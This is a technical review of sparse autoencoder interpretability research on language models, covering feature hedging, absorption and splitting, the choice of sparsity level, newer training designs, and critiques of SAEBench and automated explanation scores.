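Real concepts aren't orthogonal and latents fire at many different strengths, so the rule and the one-half threshold won't hold exactly. Blending still seems to have an advantage, and in this example restricting activations to zero or one makes that advantage smaller. Suppose the joint latent may fire at any strength. When only i is present, it can fire weakly and reconstruct half of the input, for an error of 0.5 instead of 1. The expected error falls from 0.25 to 0.125. L0 rises to 0.75, the same as for the pure latents for i and j, so the blended dictionary has half the error of the best pure one at equal L0.

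Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts packed into 6 dimensions, where the concepts can't all be orthogonal. They varied L0 from 1 to 8 and the strength of a penalty on impurity. At a given L0, the best reconstruction error got visibly worse as they required purer latents. The theorem already guarantees that the error can't improve, so the useful finding is that it increased rather than staying the same.

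Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, had already found the same kind of blending in tiny SAEs, and they trace it to the squared error in the loss. Their simplest SAE has one latent and two features to represent. Suppose feature 1 appears alone on 30% of inputs, both appear on 10%, and feature 2 never appears alone. If the latent points at an angle φ away from feature 1 and toward feature 2, then

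expected error = 0.3·sin²φ + 0.1·(1 − sin 2φ)

A pure latent for feature 1 has φ = 0 and an error of 0.10. Tilting the latent to roughly 17 degrees gives the lowest error, about 0.07. The tilted latent reconstructs the common inputs slightly worse and the rare ones much better. Stronger sparsity penalties do not help in this case because the tilted latent fires on exactly the same inputs as the pure one.

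When an SAE is too narrow to give each feature its own latent, it can reduce reconstruction error by mixing correlated features into one latent, which is called hedging. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other, which is harder to interpret than an ordinary blend. Feature absorption is a different problem that comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse in wider dictionaries.

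There is some disagreement over the exact cause. Mencattini and colleagues argue that blending depends on how often concepts occur together, and that correlation is at best a proxy. In their zero-one setting, two independent concepts that are each present 60% of the time would satisfy the condition for blending. But when Chanin and colleagues trained their one-latent SAE on two independent features, the latent stayed pure.

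The constant term probably explains most of the difference. The SAE in the independent case had one, which learned to add feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, exactly how often feature 2 appeared. Once the constant covers the average, mixing another feature into a latent improves reconstruction only if that feature appears with the latent's own feature more or less often than usual, which is what correlation measures. Mencattini and colleagues set the constant to zero, so co-occurrence alone is enough to make mixing help. Real SAEs nearly always have the constant, so correlation is probably the better guide for them.

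Setting L0 too low has a similar effect, even when the dictionary has a latent for every feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built activations from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 learned the true features. An SAE trained at an L0 of 5 blended them, but its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE given the true directions at the same L0. A frontier chart would therefore rank the correct dictionary below the wrong one at this L0.

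In a smaller experiment, they started an SAE at the correct directions but set its L0 to 1.8 when the data needed 2, and training moved it away from those directions. They also prove, for a two-feature case, that the pure solution isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error when L0 is too low. An L0 that is too high also causes blending, but many latents stayed correct in that case, while an L0 that was too low affected every latent.

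Nobody knows the right L0 for language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that probing with 16 latents worked best at an L0 of around 200 in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. This makes the frontier results from SAEBench look a bit less convincing, since the designs there are clearly ordered only at an L0 below 100. If 200 is about right, SAEs in that range can gain reconstruction accuracy by blending concepts.

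The direct evidence of blending in language models comes from adding latents to a trained SAE. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should lose part of the missing feature once a new latent represents it. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, kept training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the new directions compared with random ones. The effect was large in dictionaries of about 4,000 latents or fewer and much smaller in wide ones, but still above zero at 65,000. In one case, a new latent represented CSS stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most along its direction was for the HTML attribute that links to such files.

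Matryoshka SAEs also hedge, and their inner levels hedge more because they work like very narrow SAEs. Chanin and colleagues describe the design as reducing absorption but increasing hedging. Giving the inner levels somewhat less weight in the loss improved probing and TPP scores over both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger artificial benchmark, SynthSAEBench, has 16,384 known features. Matryoshka SAEs matched these features best but reconstructed poorly, while Matching Pursuit SAEs did the opposite. When the researchers made the features more correlated, reconstruction improved for every design except Matryoshka, while the latents became slightly worse at detecting their features. Hedging predicts this combination, although the change was small.

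Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello conclude that getting purer latents without raising L0 or error requires changing the training data, since co-occurrence in the data makes blending worthwhile. That seems too strong for SAEs in practice, which may be far from the best their class allows. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026), which all three also worked on, changes the training loss instead. The new loss encourages neighbouring patches of an image to share latents. The resulting SAEs recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 artificial settings, and their latents lined up better with concepts in the image model DINOv2, but they reconstructed worse, mostly in fine spatial detail.

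### Can the theorem test other metrics?

Since a language model's true concepts are unknown, Mencattini and colleagues ask which SAEBench scores behave as impurity should. They reason that if greater purity requires a higher L0 or more reconstruction error, an SAE with lower L0 and lower error should be less pure.

They compare every pair of SAEs in which one has an L0 and an error no higher than the other's, and at least one of the two lower. They expect this SAE, the one with the tighter budget, to be at least as impure as the other. The violation rate V is the share of these pairs in which the metric rates the tighter SAE as purer. V should be 0 for a perfect metric and about 0.5 for a random one. They also compute a rank correlation, rho, between the impurity score and the sum of each SAE's ranks on L0 and error, with the sign flipped so that +1 is ideal.

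The scores came from SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on Gemma-2-2B:

| Metric | V, TopK | rho, TopK | V, ReLU | rho, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated explanation | 0.89 | −0.68 | 0.99 | −0.63 |
| Unlearning | 0.76 | −0.54 | 0.79 | −0.43 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.86 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 0.61 | −0.15 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| TPP | 0.53 | +0.13 | 0.86 | −0.49 |
| RAVEL, other facts unchanged | 0.52 | +0.11 | 0.78 | −0.39 |
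| Absorption | 0.48 | +0.18 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| Feature splitting | 0.44 | +0.21 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | +0.19 | 0.71 | −0.30 |

No metric clearly passes. On TopK SAEs, the researchers report weak agreement for sparse probing and feature splitting, though absorption also has a V below 0.5 and a positive rho. On ReLU SAEs, every rho is negative. The explanation score, the most expensive metric, does worst in both groups, and the researchers suggest it may be an unreliable measure of impurity.

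I don't think the theorem supports that conclusion.

The theorem compares the best SAEs under different limits, but the test compares individual trained SAEs, which may be far from the best. For example, an untrained SAE with random directions can have a high L0, a large error and badly blended latents, and a well-trained SAE would do better on all three. The test would count that pair as a violation even if the metric were the true impurity, but the theorem would still hold.

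The theorem can't rule out any metric, because its proof works for any score. Even if each SAE in a collection is given a random score, the lowest score among the SAEs that meet a given limit on L0 and error can only fall or stay the same as the limit loosens. To predict how pairs of SAEs compare, one also has to assume that all the SAEs lie close to the frontier of a single class.

The choice of pairs makes this assumption especially doubtful. Among TopK SAEs of one width, a higher L0 normally brings a lower error, so neither SAE in a pair has both the lower L0 and the lower error. The test excludes such pairs. Most of the remaining pairs probably compare a wide dictionary with a narrow one. Mencattini and colleagues don't state which widths they included, but SAEBench has three.

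In SAEBench, explanation scores generally rise with dictionary width, as reconstruction does, and often rise as L0 falls. Both trends would push V for the explanation score toward 1. This need not be a fault in the score. Hedging also falls as dictionaries get wider, so even a metric that tracked hedging perfectly could fail the test. Absorption increases with width, so it isn't obvious how overall impurity should change.

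Rho has a related problem. If six SAEs lie on one trade-off curve, ranking them by L0 gives the reverse of ranking them by error. The two ranks then add up to 7 for every SAE, so no metric can correlate with the sum. Even the true impurity could get a rho far from 1 on a collection made up mostly of such curves.

Experiments on artificial data show that trained SAEs can differ in overall quality as well as in their position on a trade-off. In a version of SynthSAEBench with a deeper hierarchy of features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained every design at an L0 of 25. JumpReLU and BatchTopK beat the standard ReLU design on both reconstruction and recovery of the true features. These comparisons are between designs, whereas Mencattini and colleagues treated TopK and ReLU separately. But SAEs of the same design can also differ in width or in how well training went.

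The numbers are still useful for seeing how the metrics relate to each other. Among TopK SAEs, when one dictionary is better on both L0 and reconstruction, it also has the better explanation score 89% of the time. The metrics agree here, even though this counts as failure in the test. The same dictionary has the better sparse probing score only 35% of the time, which looks like a real conflict, but the figure is 71% for ReLU SAEs. The results have no error bars, so the values near 50% may mean very little.

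Mencattini and colleagues present the test only as a necessary condition and as evidence of misalignment in current evaluations, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability. Scoring SAEs of known quality is a more direct way to check a metric. Chanin does this with 35 SAEs trained on artificial activations, three deliberately damaged ones, and a perfect one built from the true features.

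## Do absorption and splitting get worse as dictionaries get sparser?

A dictionary can contain the wrong latents even when it reconstructs every activation perfectly. Hedging blends concepts to improve a poor reconstruction, whereas feature absorption uses fewer active latents without changing the reconstruction. In absorption, a general latent stops firing on some of its cases because more specific latents already cover them. Absorption gets worse in language models as L0 falls, but raising L0 causes other errors. Most of the evidence comes from one spelling task.

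### Why a gap saves a latent

Suppose 10% of tokens mention a mammal and 2% mention a pig, so every pig token is also a mammal token. A dictionary can represent these concepts in two ways:

| Token | Share of tokens | Active latents, separate "mammal" and "pig" | Active latents, with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Other mammal | 8% | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| **Average per token** | | **0.12** | **0.10** |

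In the last column, the general latent fires on every mammal except pigs, and the pig latent's direction is the sum of the mammal and pig directions. Both dictionaries give the same reconstruction, so any pressure toward sparsity favours the one whose general latent skips pigs. The L1 penalty also favours it, even though it sums activation strengths rather than counting active latents. If both concepts have strength 1 and orthogonal directions, the pig latent must fire at 1.41 to supply both, and the average penalty falls from 0.12 to 0.108.

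A researcher who looks at the general latent's strongest examples will see dogs, cows and whales and label it "mammal". The label is correct in nearly every case, but the examples don't show that the latent fails to activate on pigs.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named absorption in *A is for Absorption* and reproduced it in a toy SAE with four features and four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE learned all four. When feature 1 fired only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 also took on feature 0's direction.

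The gap can be partial. When the strength of feature 0 varied slightly, its latent still fired on inputs with both features, but at 0.22 instead of 1.00. One combined latent can't track two strengths that vary separately, so feature 0's latent fires weakly to correct the difference. A partial gap also appeared when the hierarchy wasn't strict. When feature 1 appeared without feature 0 in 5% of cases, feature 0's latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both.

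TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but when absorption saves a latent, another can be active in its place. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE with 12 features and a budget of 2 active latents per input. By the probabilities they give, an average input contains 2.14 features, slightly over budget, and absorption lowers the number of latents needed to 1.90. So this SAE had to absorb features or leave some reconstruction error. A TopK SAE with a large enough budget should gain much less from absorption, but the experiment doesn't test that case.

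### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letters of words, because they could label these with certainty. "Starts with S" is a general concept, and words such as "short" are its special cases. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letters of words and, for each letter, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the whole activation. They then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

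One latent in layer 3 detected "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it catches. This latent did not fire on "short", which the probe classified correctly. A different latent, which fires on variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

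Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the answer, but had little effect once the S component had been removed from the latent's direction. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" through this latent.

They turned this case into a general measurement:

1. For each letter, find the main latent or latents that detect it.
2. Collect words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
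3. On each of these words, estimate how much each active latent contributes to the correct answer.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent contributes far more than any other and its direction has some overlap with the probe.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe gets right.

Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with lower L0. It appeared in every dictionary tested, including a smaller set of ReLU and TopK SAEs trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. There was no obvious trend across layers.

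Latents in low-L0 dictionaries had high precision but low recall. Those in high-L0 dictionaries fired on more of the right words, but also on many wrong ones. Average F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also differed by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

The researchers consider their absorption rate an underestimate because it ignores general latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has by then moved the letter information to a later token, and changing latents at the original word no longer affects the answer.

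### How splitting differs from absorption

Feature splitting replaces one general latent with several narrower ones. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Using both instead of one raised F1 by about 0.08. They count a split whenever an extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, and they found splits more often at lower L0.

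Splitting can reduce the number of active latents as much as absorption does. If every kind of mammal has its own latent and each one includes the mammal direction, the general latent never needs to fire, and the average is again 0.10 active latents per token. But a split is easier to find and repair, because a user who wants "starts with L" can combine the two latents. With absorption, the exceptions look arbitrary, and the user would have to search the whole dictionary for the missing cases.

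Researchers disagree about how harmful splitting is. Chanin and colleagues say that it isn't necessarily a problem, and that a pair of narrower latents may sometimes be more useful. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* treats it as a more serious problem. If a dictionary has separate latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation, it lacks a concept that the model may use. Splitting also takes up latents that could represent other concepts. In earlier work that the paper describes, only about a third of the latents in a dictionary of twice the size represented new concepts.

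### Counting partial absorption

Karvonen and colleagues changed the metric for SAEBench after finding that many cases of absorption were partial or involved several latents. They measure how much of the probe's letter direction each latent supplies. Call the main latents' contribution M and the total positive contribution of the other latents A. If M falls short of the amount in the original activation, then

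absorption score = A / (A + M)

and otherwise the score is 0. Suppose a word's activation contains 10 units of the "starts with S" direction, the main latent supplies 3 and other latents supply 6. The score is 6/9, or 0.67. The original metric would give this word 0 because the main latent is still firing. The final figure is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

The new version works at every layer because it doesn't depend on the model's answers, but it loses the causal check that made the "short" example convincing. Its settings also have no minimum contribution, so a latent that points slightly toward the letter direction by accident counts as an absorber. A dictionary with hundreds of active latents probably has more of these accidental contributions, which would raise its score. But in SAEBench, absorption falls as L0 rises, so this flaw probably doesn't explain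 the trend and may even make it look weaker than it is.

Absorption also gets worse as dictionaries get wider, probably because a large dictionary has room for thousands of latents for individual words, such as "short", that a small one has to leave out. Each of these latents can absorb the feature for its word's first letter.

### How Matryoshka training closes the gaps

The nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE might be the first 2,000 latents, the first 8,000 and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the squared errors of their separate reconstructions:

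loss = error using the first m₁ latents + error using the first m₂ latents + … + error using all latents

Suppose the smallest group has a mammal latent but no pig latent, since pigs are rarer. On a pig token, the group can at best reconstruct the mammal direction, which leaves a squared error of 1 for the missing pig direction. If the mammal latent doesn't fire on pigs, the error is 2. Not firing therefore adds 0.02 to the average loss, and it adds the same amount again for every larger group that still has no pig latent.

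In an ordinary SAE, the gap did not worsen reconstruction, because the pig latent could fill it. Here the smaller groups must reconstruct the input without the pig latent, so the mammal latent has to keep firing on pigs. The pig latent then only needs to supply what is specific to pigs.

The protection applies only between groups. If the mammal and pig latents are both in the smallest group, the pig latent can still absorb the mammal direction. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes two versions, one with fixed group sizes and one that draws new sizes for every training batch. The random version probably protects more pairs because its group boundaries move.

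The same work gives an example of these gaps in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had one latent for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

Matryoshka training leads to hedging in the inner groups and slightly worse reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that it also does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or L0 values. Two Matryoshka SAEs could therefore have equally low absorption but contain different general concepts.

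### Finding the right L0

A low L0 also makes an SAE blend correlated features, as described earlier, and this blending is hard to undo. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* on their artificial data, where the correct L0 is 11. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training still learned the correct features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

They propose a way to find the right L0 without labels. Latents that blend the same features point in more similar directions, so the overlap between directions should be lowest at the correct L0. Their measure is

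c = average over all pairs of latents of |cosine similarity between their directions|

In the artificial data, c was lowest at an L0 of 11, the true value. The curve also has a clear minimum for Llama-3.2-1B, but for layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B it is nearly flat over a wide range around its minimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore look for the "elbow", the point just before c jumps as L0 gets too low. The elbow is near 200 in both models, which matches the 16-latent probing results mentioned earlier.

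The agreement with probing is encouraging, but the elbow is a looser criterion than the minimum that worked on artificial data, and it seems to have been chosen partly because it matches the probing results. The researchers acknowledge that c is better at ruling out bad values than at picking the best one. They recommend using it alongside other tests, and think the case for it is strongest in fields such as biology, where labelled probing tasks may not exist.

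There may not be one right L0 for a whole dictionary. In Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more blended. The researchers suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on probing at high L0, which fits this explanation because JumpReLU SAEs have a separate threshold for each latent.

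Single latents detected first letters best at a lower L0, between 25 and 100. A single latent has to be precise, while a classifier with 16 latents can combine several imprecise ones, so the best L0 can reasonably differ between the two tests.

### Penalising the gap directly

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method meant to reduce absorption without nested groups. It attributes absorption to sparsity rules that are applied to each input separately. On a single pig token, these rules always favor one active latent over two. It takes many inputs to see that the mammal latent should behave consistently.

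Their penalty therefore covers a batch. For each latent, they square its activations on all the inputs, add them up and take the square root. They then add this figure to the same figure for the latent with the most similar direction. Suppose a batch of 100 tokens has two pigs and eight other mammals:

| Measure | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations (L1) | 12 | 10.8 |
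| Sum of the two batch figures | √10 + √2 = 4.58 | √8 + √4 = 4.83 |

The L1 penalty encourages absorption, while the batch penalty encourages separate latents. C²R also multiplies the batch penalty by the squared cosine similarity of the two latents, so this penalty is almost zero for unrelated latents.

The batch figures alone would not entirely remove the problem. In this example their sum is lowest, at 4.47, when the pig latent takes over a third of the mammal direction. Jin and colleagues derived the general threshold above which the sum discourages absorption, and found that 88.1% of the absorbing pairs in their trained SAEs were above it. By their figures, the typical threshold is only about 10%. Below it, the similarity weight has to discourage absorption by pushing the two directions apart.

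They tested C²R on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 100, training each design five times. OrtSAE, an earlier design, directly penalises latents that point in similar directions. The prediction score is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged and 0 if it harms them as much as setting the activation to zero would.

| Design | Absorption | Latents per letter | Prediction score |
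|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 | 0.9597 |

C²R cut absorption by about two thirds compared with BatchTopK and reconstructed equally well. Jin and colleagues describe it as consistently best on absorption in this test, but Matryoshka's absorption is lower in their own results, and also on Llama-3-8B (0.035 against 0.041). Their better argument is that C²R doesn't worsen reconstruction, though its advantage over Matryoshka here is small, and the two had the same prediction score at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The ranges for C²R and OrtSAE overlap, so this test doesn't clearly show which is better.

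The designs differ in splitting by only one or two latents in total, since across 26 letters, 1.10 latents per letter comes to about 28.5 latents and 1.04 comes to 27. A first-letter test at this L0 therefore gives very little evidence about which design splits less.

A stronger C²R penalty brings the trade-off back. In one experiment, doubling the penalty reduced absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 but also lowered the prediction score from 0.963 to 0.952.

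The designs in the table all have an L0 of 100, yet their absorption ranges from 0.04 to 0.19. Lowering L0 tends to increase absorption, but the training method can matter as much as the sparsity level.

### When is sparser really worse?

This table adds the first-letter results to the SAEBench trends described earlier:

| Effect of lower L0 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Usually better | Explanation scores, precision of first-letter latents |
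| Usually worse | Absorption, splitting, recall of first-letter latents, loss recovered, RAVEL, TPP |
| Best at a middle value | Sparse probing, SCR, F1 on first letters |

The first two rows conflict less than they seem to, because a latent that fires on fewer words is often easier to describe and makes fewer false detections, even if it misses many of the words it should catch. A lower L0 may be a reasonable choice for quickly describing what is active on an input, but detecting every case of a behaviour, such as deception, requires recall, so absorption is a much greater concern there.

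Sparser dictionaries also concentrate activity in fewer latents. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured each latent's share of the total activation on an input. The ten latents that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of the total in the median SAE and more than 30% in some. On GPT-2 small, activity was more concentrated at lower L0 in 17 of 18 combinations of design and width. These dominant latents also tended to be less interpretable and more redundant. A low L0 may therefore come partly from silencing minor latents rather than from splitting the activation into cleaner parts.

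Latents are no purer at very high L0. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that at an L0 of 640, the main latent for a letter fired on at least half of the words beginning with each of 8.9 different letters, on average. The paper treats two-letter beginnings, such as "st" within "s", as special cases of a letter, and argues that absorption, hierarchy and polysemanticity are the same relation at three levels of sparsity. The general latent misses its own special cases when the dictionary is sparsest, and also fires on many other letters' cases when it is least sparse.

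Most of this evidence depends on spelling. Papers on newer designs, such as *Tree SAE* (2026), also use first letters to measure absorption and splitting, so improvements on the task could reflect how well a design handles spelling in particular. The task gives absorption unusually many opportunities because each of the 26 first-letter concepts covers a huge number of words, many of which have their own latents in a wide dictionary. Concepts such as "mammal" or "Asia" have fewer special cases, and a model may not represent "mammal" at full strength every time it reads "pig".

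The arithmetic behind absorption applies to any hierarchy, and the "Lily" example shows a similar gap outside spelling. So absorption very likely happens in other hierarchies too, but its rate could be quite different. Even on first letters, BatchTopK SAEs had an absorption score of 0.147 on Llama-3-8B and 0.007 on Qwen3-8B at the same layer number and L0.

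## Can automated explanation scores tell good dictionaries from bad ones?

Explanation scores will rarely detect absorption, even though it makes a latent's description inaccurate. If a latent described as "mammals" doesn't fire on pigs, its score drops only when a test snippet mentions a pig and no other mammal, and SAEBench's ten random snippets will seldom include such a snippet.

The score is also poor at separating SAE designs. Zhang and Wang note that statistically significant differences are hard to get with it. Chanin compared Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested levels, and noise from training hid any difference in their explanation scores. The judging itself is fairly repeatable. Five runs of the test on one Gemma Scope SAE gave scores around 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

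Explanation scores tend to rise as L0 falls, while loss recovered drops. This probably explains much of the negative correlation that Zhang and Wang found between the two scores across 246 SAEs from SAEBench (Spearman −0.66, and −0.88 among the smallest dictionaries). A high explanation score may therefore reflect little more than a dictionary's sparsity.

Researchers can't easily check the score against a known answer, because artificial activations have known directions but no text for a language model to describe. The main remaining check is to score dictionaries that should be bad.

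### A describable latent can still mix concepts

A high explanation score doesn't guarantee that a latent represents a single concept. Zhang and Wang point out that a latent with five unrelated triggers can score as well as a latent with only one if its description lists all five. Latents that activate often have an advantage because they give the language model more examples to draw on.

Gao and colleagues criticised the older simulation method because it mostly rewards descriptions that cover all of a latent's firings, even if they also cover many other cases. For example, the description "stop" can score well for a latent that fires only on phrases like "don't stop".

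The choice of test snippets can also distort scores. Zhang and Wang describe a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. Twenty random snippets of 32 tokens would have about a 6% chance of including either. If neither appears, a judge that always answers "doesn't fire" gets a perfect score regardless of the description. A latent that fires on nearly every token has the opposite problem, because the test has no negative examples.

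SAEBench avoids the extreme case by including four snippets on which the latent fires, but a mixed latent can still score well. Suppose the latent fires more strongly on Socrates, so the description mentions only him and the two strongest snippets are both about him. If the other two are about Los Angeles, the judge still gets 12 of 14 right, a score of 0.86. That is slightly above the average score for latents in the Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin tested, even though the description leaves out half of what the latent responds to.

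Most current tests also ignore how strongly a latent fires. Zhang and Wang checked this with 80 invented latents, each with one kind of text that activated it strongly, one moderately and one not at all. They wrote a correct description of each latent and a second that swapped the strong and moderate cases. Scoring methods based on whether a latent fires scored the correct description higher for at most 22 of the 80. A method that predicts activation strength in discrete steps did so for 67, and Zhang and Wang's own ranking test, described below, did so for all 80. They designed the experiment around the distinction their test measures, so its perfect result isn't surprising. The experiment shows that scoring methods can miss errors about activation strength, but it doesn't measure how often this matters for real latents.

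### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to score dictionaries that should be bad. They trained normal SAEs alongside three handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder has random detectors that never change, so only the thresholds and the directions learn.
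- The soft-frozen decoder is the version described earlier, whose directions must stay close to their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

If the usual metrics measure how well a dictionary has learned the model's features, a normal SAE should beat all three clearly. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of about 74,000 latents. These are the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160:

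| Dictionary | Variance explained | One-latent probing | RAVEL (causal editing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 on automated explanation, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Guessing would score 0.50, because the test used equal numbers of snippets that did and didn't activate the latent. The soft-frozen dictionary therefore achieved 95% of the trained one's gain over guessing.

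The gap of 0.02 may be noise, since it comes from a single run on 200 latents per dictionary. Chanin's figures imply that with SAEBench's version of the score, which uses 1,000 latents, a difference must be about 0.016 to be reliable. If most of the noise comes from which latents are drawn, the threshold with 200 latents would be about 0.035.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, which seems right. They also conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, which is too strong. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each metric. The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline does that well on both. Over three random seeds, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and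 20 of 30 on editing.

### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen dictionary is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is essentially no chance that any starting direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with a given concept's direction. They infer that the dictionary could have found the model's features only by luck, but a latent can be useful without being that close.

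Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.02, which means a starting direction is nearly perpendicular to any given concept. So the latent can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach about 0.6 with the concept, far above chance, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with the concept. The probing score fell slightly, from 0.659 to 0.637, and the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

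Explanation and probing scores also don't depend directly on the decoder's directions. Both use only the latent activations, which the encoder computes, and the encoder trains freely in both frozen-decoder versions. The soft-frozen result therefore shows that an SAE can learn describable firing patterns while its directions stay partly random, not that random firing patterns are easy to describe.

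The frozen encoder is the better control for that question, and explanation scores do differ there. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Some of those high scores are probably luck, because among tens of thousands of random detectors, a few will happen to respond to a nameable pattern. Luck raises probing scores even more, since probing picks the best latent in the whole dictionary for each concept.

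RAVEL does use the directions, but half of its score is for leaving other facts unchanged, so a dictionary whose edits do nothing can score about 0.5. On one layer of Llama-3-8B, a frozen-decoder version explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Similar RAVEL scores on that layer are therefore weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

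Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is more informative because the trained SAE scores well above 0.5 there. The frozen decoder scores only 0.554, so completely random directions mostly fail the editing test, although partly random ones pass it.

### What can a score that half-random dictionaries pass still show?

A low explanation score is still informative, because a dictionary isn't much help for interpreting a model if nobody can describe where most of its latents fire. A high score for a single latent means its label is a decent guide to when the latent fires, which is useful for searching or browsing a dictionary.

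Ranking good dictionaries is harder. If a new design scores 0.01 higher than an old one, and making the old one's directions mostly random lowers its score by only 0.02, the higher score is weak evidence that the new design found more of the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design, preferably with several seeds, and reporting the gap on each metric. This would help, though it means training four dictionaries instead of one.

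An earlier paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), compared models rather than dictionaries. It applied SAEs to transformers with randomly initialised weights. These models have learned nothing, but the SAEs still found features in them, and explanation metrics did not distinguish them from trained models.

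A likely reason is that even a random network carries information about the words in its input, and words are easy to describe. A latent that fires on "dog" could score well in a trained or a random network. Explanation scores may therefore partly measure structure in the text, and a good score isn't evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned to compute.

### Should busy latents count for more?

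In the usual average over latents, one that fires on almost every token counts the same as one that fires once in 100,000. Zhang and Wang argue that this hides faults in the latents that matter most when people use a dictionary to trace a model's computation. For latent i on one input, dominance is the share of total activation described earlier:

dominance = zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

They then average this over all inputs. A latent that supplies 5% of the total on every token has a mean dominance of 5%, while one that supplies half the total, but only on one token in 1,000, has a mean dominance of 0.05%.

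Zhang and Wang ranked each dictionary's latents by mean dominance, split them into four equal groups and sampled 20 latents from each. A small open model, Mistral-7B, wrote a short description of each latent from the 20 texts that activated it most. Zhang and Wang sorted the latent's remaining texts into high, middle and low activation. In each of 20 questions, the same model received one text from each level and had to order the three by activation, using only the description.

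A latent's score is the share of questions answered with exactly the right order, and random guessing gets one in six. Every question includes a strong example, so the test can't be reduced to always answering "doesn't fire". But it needs at least 80 texts on which a latent fires, so it leaves out the rarest latents, whose scores were a problem in the first place.

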